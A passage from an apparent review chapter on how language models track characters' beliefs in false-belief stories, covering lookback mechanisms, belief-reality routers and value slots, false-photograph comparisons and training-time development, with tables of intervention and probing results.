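*Agentic Large Language Models* takes these results to mean that models' representations are brittle, like their answers. But the two kinds of brittleness come from different tests. Most of Ullman's changes reversed the right answer. In the new stories by de Haan and colleagues, Jake can see into the box or a friend tells him what it contains, so a model that keeps its old answer is wrong. Bortoletto and colleagues' changes leave every label the same, so the model should ignore them.

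The closest behavioural match to the random tokens is the unrelated details that Nickel and colleagues added to their stories. Those details did not change the average score when models answered directly, whereas the random tokens lowered the probes' accuracy. The comparison is rough, since a sentence about museum pieces is ordinary English and the ten tokens are a jumble of scripts and word fragments. But it suggests that irrelevant material may disturb the decoded belief more than it disturbs the answers.

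To find out why models fail when the facts change, an experimenter would have to probe stories like Jake's, and should do so with a probe trained only on ordinary stories. A new probe trained on transparent-box stories could learn that "see-through" reverses the usual label, and so supply the inference that the model had failed to make. If the original probe indicated that Jake expects shoes in a see-through box of toys, the model would have gone wrong before it began to answer. If the probe got Jake's belief right but the model answered "shoes", the failure would lie between the belief and the answer.

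Research on newer models has so far done more to extend probing to new material than to test how decoded beliefs respond when a story is altered. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* repeated its probing of LLaVA-Next-Video on a second dataset, MMToM-QA, to check that the method carries over. Success on a second dataset makes it less likely that the probes depend on one set of stories, but it doesn't show what happens to a decoded belief when its story changes.

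## How a model works out a character's belief from what the character saw

A probe can find Noor's belief in a model's activations without revealing how the model got from the sentence about what she saw to "oat milk". Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced these steps with interchange interventions in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). They focused on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct (2024) and repeated the main experiments on the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They make a strong case for how a model finds the right answer once it has established who did what. They are much less sure how it gets from what a character saw to what the character believes, which is the step tested by Ullman's transparent-bag example.

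### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Interchange interventions need pairs of stories that differ in one detail and still make sense. BigToM isn't flexible enough for this. In one of its stories, opening a gate releases flood water, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote their own collection, CausalToM, from templates that can take any of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents.

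In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model answers a question about what one of them believes a container holds. In the basic version, neither sees what the other does, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". Other versions state who can see whom, as in "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." The right answer to the same question is then "coffee".

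No character in these stories has a false belief, because the beer stays in the bottle and the coffee stays in the cup. Each character either has a correct belief or has none. The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only when they do something themselves or can observe it. This is half of the perceptual access rule, so a model can pass the test without having already learned that seeing leads to knowing.

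Even so, only three of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tried scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who can see whom, and those are the three they studied. Adding the sentences lowered the accuracy of every model except the largest. Llama-3-70B fell only from 95% to 92%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 72% to 31%.

### Tickets, tags and coats

When a model reads that Bob fills the bottle, the question hasn't appeared yet. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model stores information it can retrieve at later word positions, instead of working out every possible answer in advance. They call this pattern a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, stores one with the information and carries the other to a later position. It then retrieves the information by matching the two copies.

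In a lookback, attention copies a source reference (the coat-check number) to two positions. The copy at the earlier position is the address (the tag), and the information stored beside it is the payload (the coat). The copy at the later position is the pointer (the ticket). An attention head there compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier positions and retrieves the payload stored with the matching address.

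This comparison is how attention normally works. The head multiplies the residual stream at the later position *t* by one matrix to get a query *q*, and the residual stream at each earlier position *s* by another matrix to get a key *k*. The weight it gives to position *s* is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{u} e^{q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d}}}$$

where *d* is the length of the query and the sum runs over all the positions the head can attend to. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical, but they must produce a large product *q* · *k*. If one position's exponent is 5 higher than another's, it gets about 148 times as much weight. The head then copies forward a mixture of what the positions hold, in proportion to these weights, so a good match supplies nearly all of it.

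The numbers on the tickets are ordering IDs, which Qin Dai and two colleagues had identified in 2024. An ordering ID is a small part of a token's activation that records whether the token is the first or second of its kind in the story, whatever the word is. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first state and coffee the second.

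### Finding Carla's coffee

Suppose the question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers it with two lookbacks, and both find their match at the word "coffee".

| Lookback | Pointer at the final position | Address at "coffee" | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Second character, second object | Second character, second object | "Second state" |
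| Answer | Second state | Second state | The word "coffee" |

The binding lookback connects the character, the object and the state. While reading the story, the model copies the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", and those of Bob and the bottle to the position of "beer". The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their ordering IDs also reach the final position, where they serve as the pointer. After this lookback, the final position has a reference to the second state but not yet the word itself. The answer lookback then uses that reference as a pointer to fetch "coffee".

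If the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains, the pointer is "second character, first object", which matches neither address, and the model answers "unknown". The paper's pseudocode covers only questions whose answer is a drink, so it does not show how a failed match produces "unknown".

### An answer that neither story gives

Prakash and colleagues use two stories to test an odd prediction of the answer lookback. In the story above, Llama-3-70B answers "coffee". In the second story, Carla and her cup come first, Bob and his bottle come second, and both drinks are new, with tea in Carla's cup. The researchers ask the same question about both stories, then copy the vector at the final position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

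If that vector already contains the answer, the model should switch to "tea", and if it contains nothing relevant, the model should still answer "coffee". But if it contains only a reference to the first drink in the story, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

The model did answer "beer", consistently, when the researchers copied the vector at any layer from 34 to 52 of the model's 80. Neither run gives that answer on its own, and beer doesn't appear in the second story, so the copied vector can't have supplied the word. The model must have looked it up in the original story afterwards. When the researchers copied the vector at a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the lookup happens between layers 52 and 56. The true rate of "tea" answers is very probably above 95%. The paper plots most of its other accuracies by layer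 without stating the numbers.

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, three containers and three drinks. This is evidence that the copied vector does more than disrupt "coffee" and leave the model with the only other drink in the story, because a disrupted model would have had two wrong drinks to choose from. They also got the same result in Llama-3-70B whether they copied the whole vector or only a small part selected by training, so the result doesn't depend on how well a trained selection fits.

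To test the binding lookback, they used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vector at "beer" in the original story, where beer is the first drink, with the vector at "beer" from the second story, where beer is the second drink. They did the same with "coffee". Each position still represented the same word, but its ordering IDs had changed. The model now answered "beer" when asked about Carla's cup, most reliably when they replaced the vectors at layers 33 to 38.

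Prakash and colleagues don't explain why the effect weakens after layer 38. If the position of "beer" keeps its new ordering ID until the answer lookback, exchanging the vectors at layer 45 should also produce "beer", because the final position would attend to the drink marked as second, which is now "beer". The account may therefore be missing a detail.

They also found the source reference. Between layers 20 and 34, swapping the vectors at the characters and objects changed the answer to "beer", but only if the researchers held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, so the answer mostly stayed the same. The lookback account predicts both results, and the second would be hard to explain if the model simply passed Carla's name along to the answer.

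### Longer lists

Ordering IDs seem to work best in short texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question about who loves what. In lists of 20 such pairs, retrieval by position worked well for pairs at the beginning and end, but for pairs in the middle it explained only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour. When position pointed to the wrong pair, that pair was often a neighbour of the correct one.

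The nine models tested, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, also used two other methods, finding the answer through the name in the question or through a direct pointer to the answer word. A combination of all three methods predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. The lookbacks in CausalToM may therefore be only the simplest version of what a model does. In a long conversation with many participants, a model could lose track of a belief because it retrieves the wrong neighbour, even if it has correctly processed who saw what.

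### When Bob can see Carla

So far, the characters have known only about their own containers. Now suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, and the question is what Bob believes the cup contains. The right answer is "coffee", but the pointer "first character, second object" would match nothing.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a visibility lookback. It forms a visibility ID at the sentence about who can observe whom, and later positions use this ID to fetch information about the observed character. They suspect this information is Carla's ordering ID. With that ID, the binding lookback can search for "second character, second object" and find the coffee.

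Researchers copied activations from a story in which one character can observe the other into a story in which he can't. If the copied activations carry information about visibility, the answer should change from "unknown" to a drink. Copying activations from the visibility sentence worked between layers 10 and 23, while copying those from the question and the final position worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither set was enough alone, but copying both together worked at every layer from 10 onwards.

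Prakash and colleagues explain the gap by a mismatch between pointer and address. Copying only the visibility sentence changes the address but not the pointer, and copying only the later positions does the reverse. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that several attention heads pass the visibility information straight to the question over layers 24 to 31, without any pointer. Halfway through those layers, some of the information would still be at the visibility sentence and some would already be at the later positions, so copying either alone would give the model conflicting information. This experiment produced no result as distinctive as the unexpected "beer".

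The identity of the payload is even less certain. The researchers stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored the connection from a chosen layer onwards, trying one starting layer at a time. The intervention became less accurate, so this sentence must collect something important from earlier in the story. The researchers call it speculation that the payload is Carla's ordering ID, and say that stories with two characters can't settle the question.

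Stories with three characters might have settled it, because a model would have to retrieve one particular character out of two. All three models could answer questions about three characters when nobody saw anybody else, but none did so consistently when the story also specified who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues ran interventions only on the version without visibility. They did not examine the failures in the other version, although these occurred at the step from seeing to believing, in stories designed for this kind of analysis.

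The evidence that models use stated visibility is stronger than the evidence about how they use it. In the stories in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol sees changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief 99% of the time. When the story stated a belief outright, adding a sentence about visibility made no difference to that model. Steele and colleagues think the lookback supplies the belief's content when the model has to work it out from visibility, but they changed only the text at this step and acknowledge that they haven't located the circuit.

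### Noor's pitcher again

BigToM includes stories with false beliefs, so Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments they could on it with Llama-3-70B. They call the results preliminary. In one experiment, the original story is Noor's, and its right answer is "almond milk". The second story is unrelated, and its answer is "thrilling plot", the first of the two states it mentions. Copying the final position's vector from the second story at layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. Copying it after layer 59 made the model answer "thrilling plot".

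The layers are close to those in CausalToM.

| What the intervention shows | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| The final position refers to a state by its order | Layers 34–52 | Layers 33–51 |
| The final position holds the answer itself | After layer 56 | After layer 59 |
| Copying only the visibility sentence changes the answer | Layers 10–23 | Up to layer 17 |
| Copying only the later positions changes the answer | After layer 31 | After layer 26 |

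In the visibility experiments, the character's belief was true in one story and false in the other, and copying the activations switched the answer to the wrong state. The mechanism is therefore involved in choosing between an outdated belief and an updated one, as well as in deciding between a drink and "unknown".

This result has two limitations. First, the parts of the activations that hold the pointers differ significantly between the two collections, even though the pointers seem to do the same job. Directions that locate the pointer in CausalToM therefore may not locate it in BigToM, let alone in one of Ullman's stories. Second, BigToM's stories also include an explicit statement of whether the character noticed the change, so the intervention, like the probes, can't distinguish a representation of visibility from a trace of the word "not".

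### Glass, phone calls and labels

In every experiment so far, the text states who can see what. Ullman's characters learn the truth in other ways, such as looking through plastic or getting a phone call. No published study appears to have traced lookbacks in stories altered like this, or in stories that the model gets wrong. The table's last column is therefore an inference from the mechanism that Prakash and colleagues describe.

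| Ullman's change | How the character knows | What the lookbacks would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | She can see the popcorn | Manage without the visibility lookback, since there is no other character to fetch |
| John's containers are transparent | He can see where the cat is now | Fetch Mark's move even though John didn't observe Mark |
| Mark phones John | Mark tells him | Treat being told like observing, and fetch Mark's ordering ID |
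| Sam filled and labelled the bag | She did it herself | Choose between "popcorn" and "chocolate", both of which belong to Sam and the bag |
| The question is about Mark | He moved the cat himself | Link Mark and the cat to the box, as with Bob and his bottle |

The question about Mark should be the easiest, because the binding lookback is enough to answer it. The phone call might work too, since it connects John to Mark much as "John can observe Mark's actions" would. The transparent bag is the worst fit. Ullman wrote that the plastic is transparent, "so you can see what is inside", but didn't state what Sam sees. The model would have to infer that she looks at the bag and recognises popcorn before it had anything like a visibility ID to use.

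Nickel and colleagues' results for a version of Llama 3 70B, the model whose lookbacks Prakash and colleagues traced, fit this order. When the model answered directly, it did far better on questions about another character than on stories about transparent containers or containers that the character had filled. But Nickel and colleagues asked few questions of each kind, and simpler explanations, such as a tendency to repeat the label, would also fit the results.

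Results from older models suggest where models go wrong on the transparent-bag story. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* used 14 stories in which a character, such as Anna, finds a mislabeled transparent container. The researchers added one missing inference at a time and asked each model every question 20 times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing between the two options would give 50%.

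| Text of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |

Explaining transparency didn't help, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that GPT-3.5 failed because it didn't understand the word "transparent". Saying that Anna looks at the container helped a little. GPT-4 mostly succeeded only when the story said that she recognises the contents. Mentioning her mind or putting more text after the label doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-4 scored 27% when she recognised what the label said instead, and 56% when she "visualizes" the contents.

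So GPT-4 usually failed even when the story stated that Anna looked. Even with a visibility ID for "Anna looks at the container", the model would still have to infer that looking tells her what is inside. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) found a similar weakness in eight models, which were reasonably good at inferring what characters perceive but struggled to infer beliefs from those perceptions. CausalToM avoids both difficulties because the story states who can observe whom and the prompt explains how observing leads to belief.

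According to the SCALPEL paper, James Strachan and colleagues found that people also did relatively poorly on the transparent version of this task. Some readers may reasonably wonder why a character would read the label on a container she can see into.

Written reasoning might help by supplying the missing statement of what the character knows. For the story where Jake fills and labels the box himself, de Haan and colleagues print a reasoning trace in which the model writes that he has "direct, recent knowledge of putting them there". Later positions in the text can then look back to this statement. This could be why reasoning models do well on such stories, but nobody has checked whether a lookback retrieves the statement.

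### What the correct answers leave out

Prakash and colleagues ran their interventions on 80 samples that the model had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to start, since it is hard to test how a model reaches the right answer on samples it gets wrong. The filter also removes little, because Llama-3-70B gets over 90% of CausalToM right. The choice of task and models matters more, because the researchers wanted a task that models could reliably solve and then studied the three models out of 15 that solved it best.

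The results show that these models have a systematic way of tracking simple beliefs, which is more than Ullman's experiments suggest. The results don't show how often models use it outside such stories. When Llama-3-70B fails on a transparent container, it may never form the reference that the lookback needs, form the wrong one, or answer in some other way.

Existing methods could distinguish these possibilities. In two nearly identical SCALPEL sentences, the character either "recognizes what is inside" or "recognizes what it says". A researcher could copy the activations from the first sentence into a run on the second. If the model's answer changed from the label to the real contents, the later lookbacks would be working and only the inference about what the character knows would be missing.

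A researcher could follow up the odd "beer" result by taking the vector at the final position, around layer 45, from a run that ends in a wrong answer and copying it into a different story of the same form. The model's answer to that story would show which state the failed run had selected. If the run had selected the label, the model went wrong before the answer lookback. If it had selected the real contents, as the character's belief requires, the model went wrong afterwards. There would be good reason to say that the model had worked out the belief and failed to report it only in the second case.

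## How a model keeps belief apart from reality, and whether the mechanism is specific to minds

A model that has worked out what Noor believes can still give the wrong answer, because it has to say "oat milk" when asked about Noor and "almond milk" when asked about the pitcher. Steele and colleagues studied this choice in their July 2026 preprint, using a simpler example: "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup.

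The researchers trace these answers to two parts of the activations. A value slot, at the colour word, holds the colour, and a router, at the end of the question, determines whether the model reads out Anna's belief or the real colour. Each is a small set of directions in the residual stream, not a separate component of the network. The router may have nothing to do with minds, since a model also has to distinguish a cup's current colour from its colour in a painting or its colour yesterday.

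### One cup and two colours

Each short test item says what colour Anna thinks a cup is and what colour it really is, then ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is", and the model supplies the next word. The last ending doesn't specify belief or reality, and models mostly complete it with the real colour.

A model could get some of these right by repeating the last colour it read. Steele and colleagues therefore put the two sentences in random order and compare accuracy between the orders. A large gap means the model is relying on recency. Two colours always appear, so the model can't succeed by copying the only colour in the text either. They found that on second-order beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two.

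Most of the models are base models, and they tended to answer the reality question with the most recent colour. Four solved examples at the start of the prompt fixed this. The examples use different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items, so a model can't succeed by copying from a similar sentence.

Steele and colleagues used their painted-cup stories, in which Carol sees only one of two painters, to choose models for the internal experiments. Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter acted last. Three 7-billion-parameter models succeeded in either order. Only Qwen was tested at both sizes, so the evidence for a threshold between 3 and 7 billion parameters comes mainly from comparing different model families.

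The threshold also depends on the prompt. With four solved examples, a 3B model reached 87% on the painted cups regardless of sentence order. The examples didn't help it keep Anna's belief apart from reality, because there it learned a strategy that depended on sentence order.

Accuracy on second-order beliefs was even more sensitive to the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% as a base model and 94% after instruction training, but the base model reached 99% or more when the prompt spelled out the two steps. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on one kind of second-order story and 57% to 65% on another, where its answers mostly depended on the order in which the story mentioned the two locations.

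### Swapping a few directions at a time

Copying a whole activation from one run to another carries over everything it contains. Distributed alignment search, the method used here, is an interchange intervention that copies only a few directions and uses training to choose them:

$$h' = h + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Here *h* is the vector in the run being changed and *h*<sub>donor</sub> is the vector from the other run. The columns of *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1, usually eight out of several thousand. Multiplying by *RR*<sup>⊤</sup> keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions, so the new vector matches the donor there and the original everywhere else. Training adjusts only *R*, not the model, until the swap produces the intended answer, for example the donor's colour.

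A weakness of this method is that training might find directions that can force the answer but that the model never normally uses. Steele and colleagues test each *R* on items it wasn't trained on and compare it with random directions. As a harder test, they also train it on one question and apply it to another.

In Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, one *R* trained at the colour word to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality. Its effect was 87% to 95% as large as that of directions trained for reality questions, after allowing for the effect of random directions. Training on reality and testing on belief worked about as well. The result also held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and in the 14B model when materials replaced colours. The slot therefore holds a value that the models can use to answer either kind of question.

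Stated and inferred beliefs also share much of this slot. Directions trained on "Anna believes the cup is blue" also changed answers in the painted-cup stories, where the model must infer the belief through a lookback. In the base models, transfer was 74% to 97%. About three of the eight directions were shared, and the rest may reflect how the model obtained the belief.

Changing which painter Carol sees changed the answer in 98.5% of cases in Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B, close to the 99% in Qwen2.5-7B. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini's prompt stated a character's belief and then described a repainting. The model updated the belief in 91% of cases when the character saw the repainting and kept the old colour in 84% of cases when she didn't.

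### A perfect probe at the colour word

Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. The probe was right every time in layers 1 to 28, while probes trained on shuffled labels were near chance. From this probe alone, a researcher might reasonably conclude that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word.

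Yet swapping the value slot at the colour word changes belief answers and reality answers alike. This is consistent with the probe's success, because the slot occupies only eight of the activation's thousands of dimensions and the probe can use the rest. The probe's task is also easy, since "believes" or "reality" comes just a few words before the colour and a single attention head could copy information about which one appeared. That probably explains why the probe is already perfectly accurate in layer 1.

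The model may still use this information. When asked about Anna, it has to pick her colour over the other one, so something at "blue" must distinguish it from "red". This could be the trace of "believes", or just a mark for the first or second colour in the text. Training rewarded the slot only for changing the colour, not for including such a mark. Steele and colleagues claim only that the slot isn't what selects between belief and reality. Erasing the probe's direction at the colour words and then asking about Anna would show whether the model needs that direction.

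Likewise, even a perfect probe for Noor's belief might decode information that the model doesn't use to select its answer.

### Turning a question about the cup into one about Anna

To find the router, the researchers then intervened at the last word of the question. They took part of the model's activation from a donor text about another object in another colour, such as a belief that a bowl is green, and copied it into the end of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". If the copied part carried a colour, the model should now say "green". If it carried something like "read out the belief", the model should say "blue".

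The model answered "blue", never "green", in every held-out case. In the reverse direction, a donor about reality made the model answer "red" to a question about Anna.

Belief and reality had separate routers. The directions for belief had little effect on answers to questions about reality, and vice versa, and the two sets of directions were nearly perpendicular. The table compares these results with those for the value slot.

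| Model | Slot: effect carried over between belief and reality | Router: largest effect carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 1% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Steele and colleagues give slightly different maximums for the router, up to 28%. All are below the 30% limit they set before running Mistral and OLMo, though not before running Qwen.

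The ablation is better evidence that models use these directions, because it needs no donor. It removes the router's directions from an ordinary run. In OLMo-2-7B, this reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. The corresponding falls in Qwen2.5-7B were from 60% to 0% and from 77% to 2%. Removing eight random directions made little difference.

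The answers moved towards the other colour, so the model had not just broken down. Without the belief router, a model asked about Anna tends to answer "red", as it would if it failed an ordinary false-belief test by reporting the facts. A model that tracks the belief but fails to select it can therefore give the same wrong answer as one that doesn't track it. The ablation doesn't show that failed selection caused, for example, Mistral's errors on BigToM.

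The experiment has some technical weaknesses. Copying activations from a belief donor into a question that is already about belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some of Qwen's answers, which suggests that the copied activations weren't quite normal. The 7B Qwen models were also accurate enough for the test on only one of five samples of items, while the 14B model was accurate enough on all five.

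A bigger limitation is that the router stories state the belief outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what Anna saw. With only one believer in the story, it also doesn't have to track whose belief it is. A router trained on "believes" also worked on "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't tied to one verb. But the result doesn't show whether the model would put the right colour in the slot when Anna looks at the cup through a clear plastic bag.

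### Paintings, dreams and yesterday's cup

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion preprint dated three days after the first, replaces Anna's belief with other contexts in which the cup could have a different colour. These contexts include paintings, dreams, films, the past, reported speech and sentences such as "If things were different, the cup would be green."

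Formal theories of meaning distinguish between contexts such as belief and past time because they allow different inferences. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, even though they are the same man. But if Superman flew yesterday, so did Clark Kent. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead treated all these contexts as "mental spaces", which a sentence opens in the same way. Steele and colleagues asked which description fits language models better.

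They trained eight directions to make a model give the colour from one context, then applied them unchanged to the others. The transfer index measures how well this works:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{success in other contexts} - \text{success with random directions}}{\text{success in the original context} - \text{success with random directions}}$$

An index of 0 means the trained directions do no better than random ones, and 1 means they work as well in other contexts as in their own. Random directions succeeded 28% to 38% of the time, so the raw percentages would overstate how well the trained directions work.

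| Model | Success in other contexts | Average index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The researchers had decided in advance to call the mechanism shared if the index reached 0.7. All three averages reached that threshold, though the lowest runs for Qwen and Falcon did not. Belief was no more separate from hypothetical contexts than from the others. Painting was the exception, as its directions transferred less well than the rest. This suggests that the model has no special mechanism for stories about what a character believes.

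The choice of models is a problem for this conclusion. All three have about 3 billion parameters, and the first paper had moved up to 7 billion because smaller models couldn't reliably keep belief and reality apart. Pythia has the highest index but performed at chance when the researchers asked it for the colours of one object in several contexts, so its index isn't evidence of how a model gets such questions right. The researchers used only Qwen models and a painting to check that a swap changes the context rather than simply carrying over the donor's colour.

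The transfer may also have a simpler explanation. Each item contains one real colour and one alternative, so a signal meaning "the colour that isn't real" would work for beliefs, paintings and yesterday alike. The routers do separate when a story contains two unreal contexts. In stories that contrast Alice's earlier belief with her current one, the router for one belief had no effect on the other, even though the two beliefs shared a value slot. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two different kinds of context, such as a belief and a painting, would also separate.

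Another experiment in the companion paper tested what a model does with a value after reading it. The model learned a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, one set of directions changed the reported colour every time but never changed who got the object. Another set changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon.

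No beliefs are involved here, but predicting behaviour is part of theory of mind. If beliefs work the same way, an intervention could change a model's answer about what Noor thinks is in the pitcher without changing its prediction of what she will do with it. BigToM's separate belief and action questions would be a good way to test this.

### The outdated photograph

Psychologists asked the same question about children. In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik introduced the false-photograph test. A child takes an instant photograph, someone moves an object in the scene while the picture develops, and the child has to say where the object is in the photograph. Like Sally's belief, the photograph no longer matches the scene, but it isn't a mental state.

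Zaitchik designed the photograph test to separate difficulty with beliefs from difficulty with any representation that conflicts with reality. Preschoolers had trouble with photographs too, so their trouble with the false-belief test might not be specific to minds. Later studies found that many autistic children passed the photograph test but failed the false-belief test, which suggested that a child can have one ability without the other. Brain-imaging studies compare belief stories with photograph stories to draw the same distinction.

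*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, applied this comparison to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The prompts varied the character's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer independently. Interventions identified a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracked whether an initial representation still matched the world. These heads affected the answer for both beliefs and photographs. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer word.

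Sahin concludes that the model may solve classic false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer matches reality. The result fits the simpler reading of the companion paper and comes from a larger model. Memorising Sally-Anne stories wouldn't explain it, because the photograph stories don't feature Sally. But this is one student's study of one model, and heads that matter for both tasks may not matter equally for each. The model could also have other components that it uses only for beliefs.

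The comparison between photographs and beliefs has a weakness in studies of people as well. An old photograph isn't really false, since it correctly shows how things were when it was taken, whereas Sally's belief is about where the marble is now. A head that only tracked the difference between earlier and current states would respond to both. Psychologists later used signposts that point the wrong way, which do misrepresent the present. The evidence that Sahin's heads detect misrepresentation would be stronger if the heads also mattered for these signposts or for a can of sardines labelled as tuna.

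### James and the World Cup final

One study, the August 2026 preprint *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues), does report heads specific to beliefs. It describes a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about language models and runs the experiments itself. In one project, a model is told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. It then has to give either the location James believes or the real one, New Jersey.

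The system ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B by their importance for each question and then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off one head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts was still 71%. Switching off three heads in later layers lowered accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. Switching off random heads made little difference. Wang and colleagues report similar heads in OLMo.

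They call the first an attributed-belief head and the others personal-belief heads, because in the latter case the model is supposed to stick to its own view of the facts. But James's belief is in the prompt, whereas the model must recall the location of the final from training. The heads could therefore be separating prompt text from memory, rather than James's belief from the model's own. A head that copies "Los Angeles" from the prompt would help with James's belief, and heads that recall "New Jersey" would interfere with it, which matches the results. Replacing James with a misprinted poster, which has no beliefs, would help decide between the two explanations.

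Steele and colleagues' cup stories don't have this problem, because both colours are in the text. The Mechanist experiment, on the other hand, shows that the heads can affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to recognise which kind of question the model faced, then amplified the matching heads. This raised Pythia-1B's accuracy by a net 8.8 points, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt.

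### What models learn first

After about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B could report James's stated belief well. It took much longer to learn to report the facts correctly after reading about his belief. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, preprint, June 2026) looked at beliefs that a model has to infer, and found that models learned to get the facts right before the beliefs.

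The researchers tested versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved during training, on the same 192 passages that Trott and colleagues had used. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. They added questions about the situation itself, such as where the wine started, where it ended up, and who moved it. If reasoning about beliefs builds on an understanding of events, a model should learn to answer these questions before it can answer questions about beliefs.

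OLMo 2 13B generally learned where the wine was, and who had moved it, before it improved on questions about David's belief, and its accuracy on the questions about location and mover ended up higher. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had found that OLMo 2 also learns grammar much earlier than it learns to pass false-belief tasks. The small OLMo model never did well despite a similar amount of training. The Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens compared with 5 trillion for OLMo 2 13B, stayed around chance at every size. Neither model size nor the amount of training text was therefore enough alone.

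The order is what we would expect if the model were building up to theory of mind, but the errors don't fit that explanation. The table shows how often OLMo 2 13B chose the garage, where David had left the wine. The figures are calculated from the accuracies that Rivière and colleagues report, averaged over training, so they don't describe the finished model.

| What David saw | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
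|---|---|---|
| He missed the move | 68% | 30% |
| He watched the move | 50% | 22% |

Whether David saw the move changed the model's choice by 8 to 18 points, and the wording of the last sentence changed it by 28 to 38. The model chose the old location, the garage, more often when the sentence included "thinks", even when David knew about the new location. Late in the main training phase, the model suddenly began to choose the garage more often in two of the four cases. This raised its accuracy when David had missed the move and the sentence lacked "thinks", but lowered it when he had watched the move and the sentence included "thinks". Later training improved the answers when David had missed the move and the sentence lacked "thinks", but the bias from "thinks" remained.

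The researchers also asked about Marta, who moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is. At the end of its main training phase, OLMo 2 13B still favoured the garage to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the". It was also more likely to choose the garage for Marta when David had missed the move, as if she shared his ignorance. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat.

The error may come from a router that switches to the outdated location when it encounters the word "thinks", no matter who is thinking. This is a guess, since Steele and colleagues found the OLMo router in a smaller model and with stated beliefs. If it is right, removing the belief router from OLMo 2 13B should make the model answer "fridge" about Marta. If the model still answered "garage", the mistake would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from storing David's belief as Marta's.

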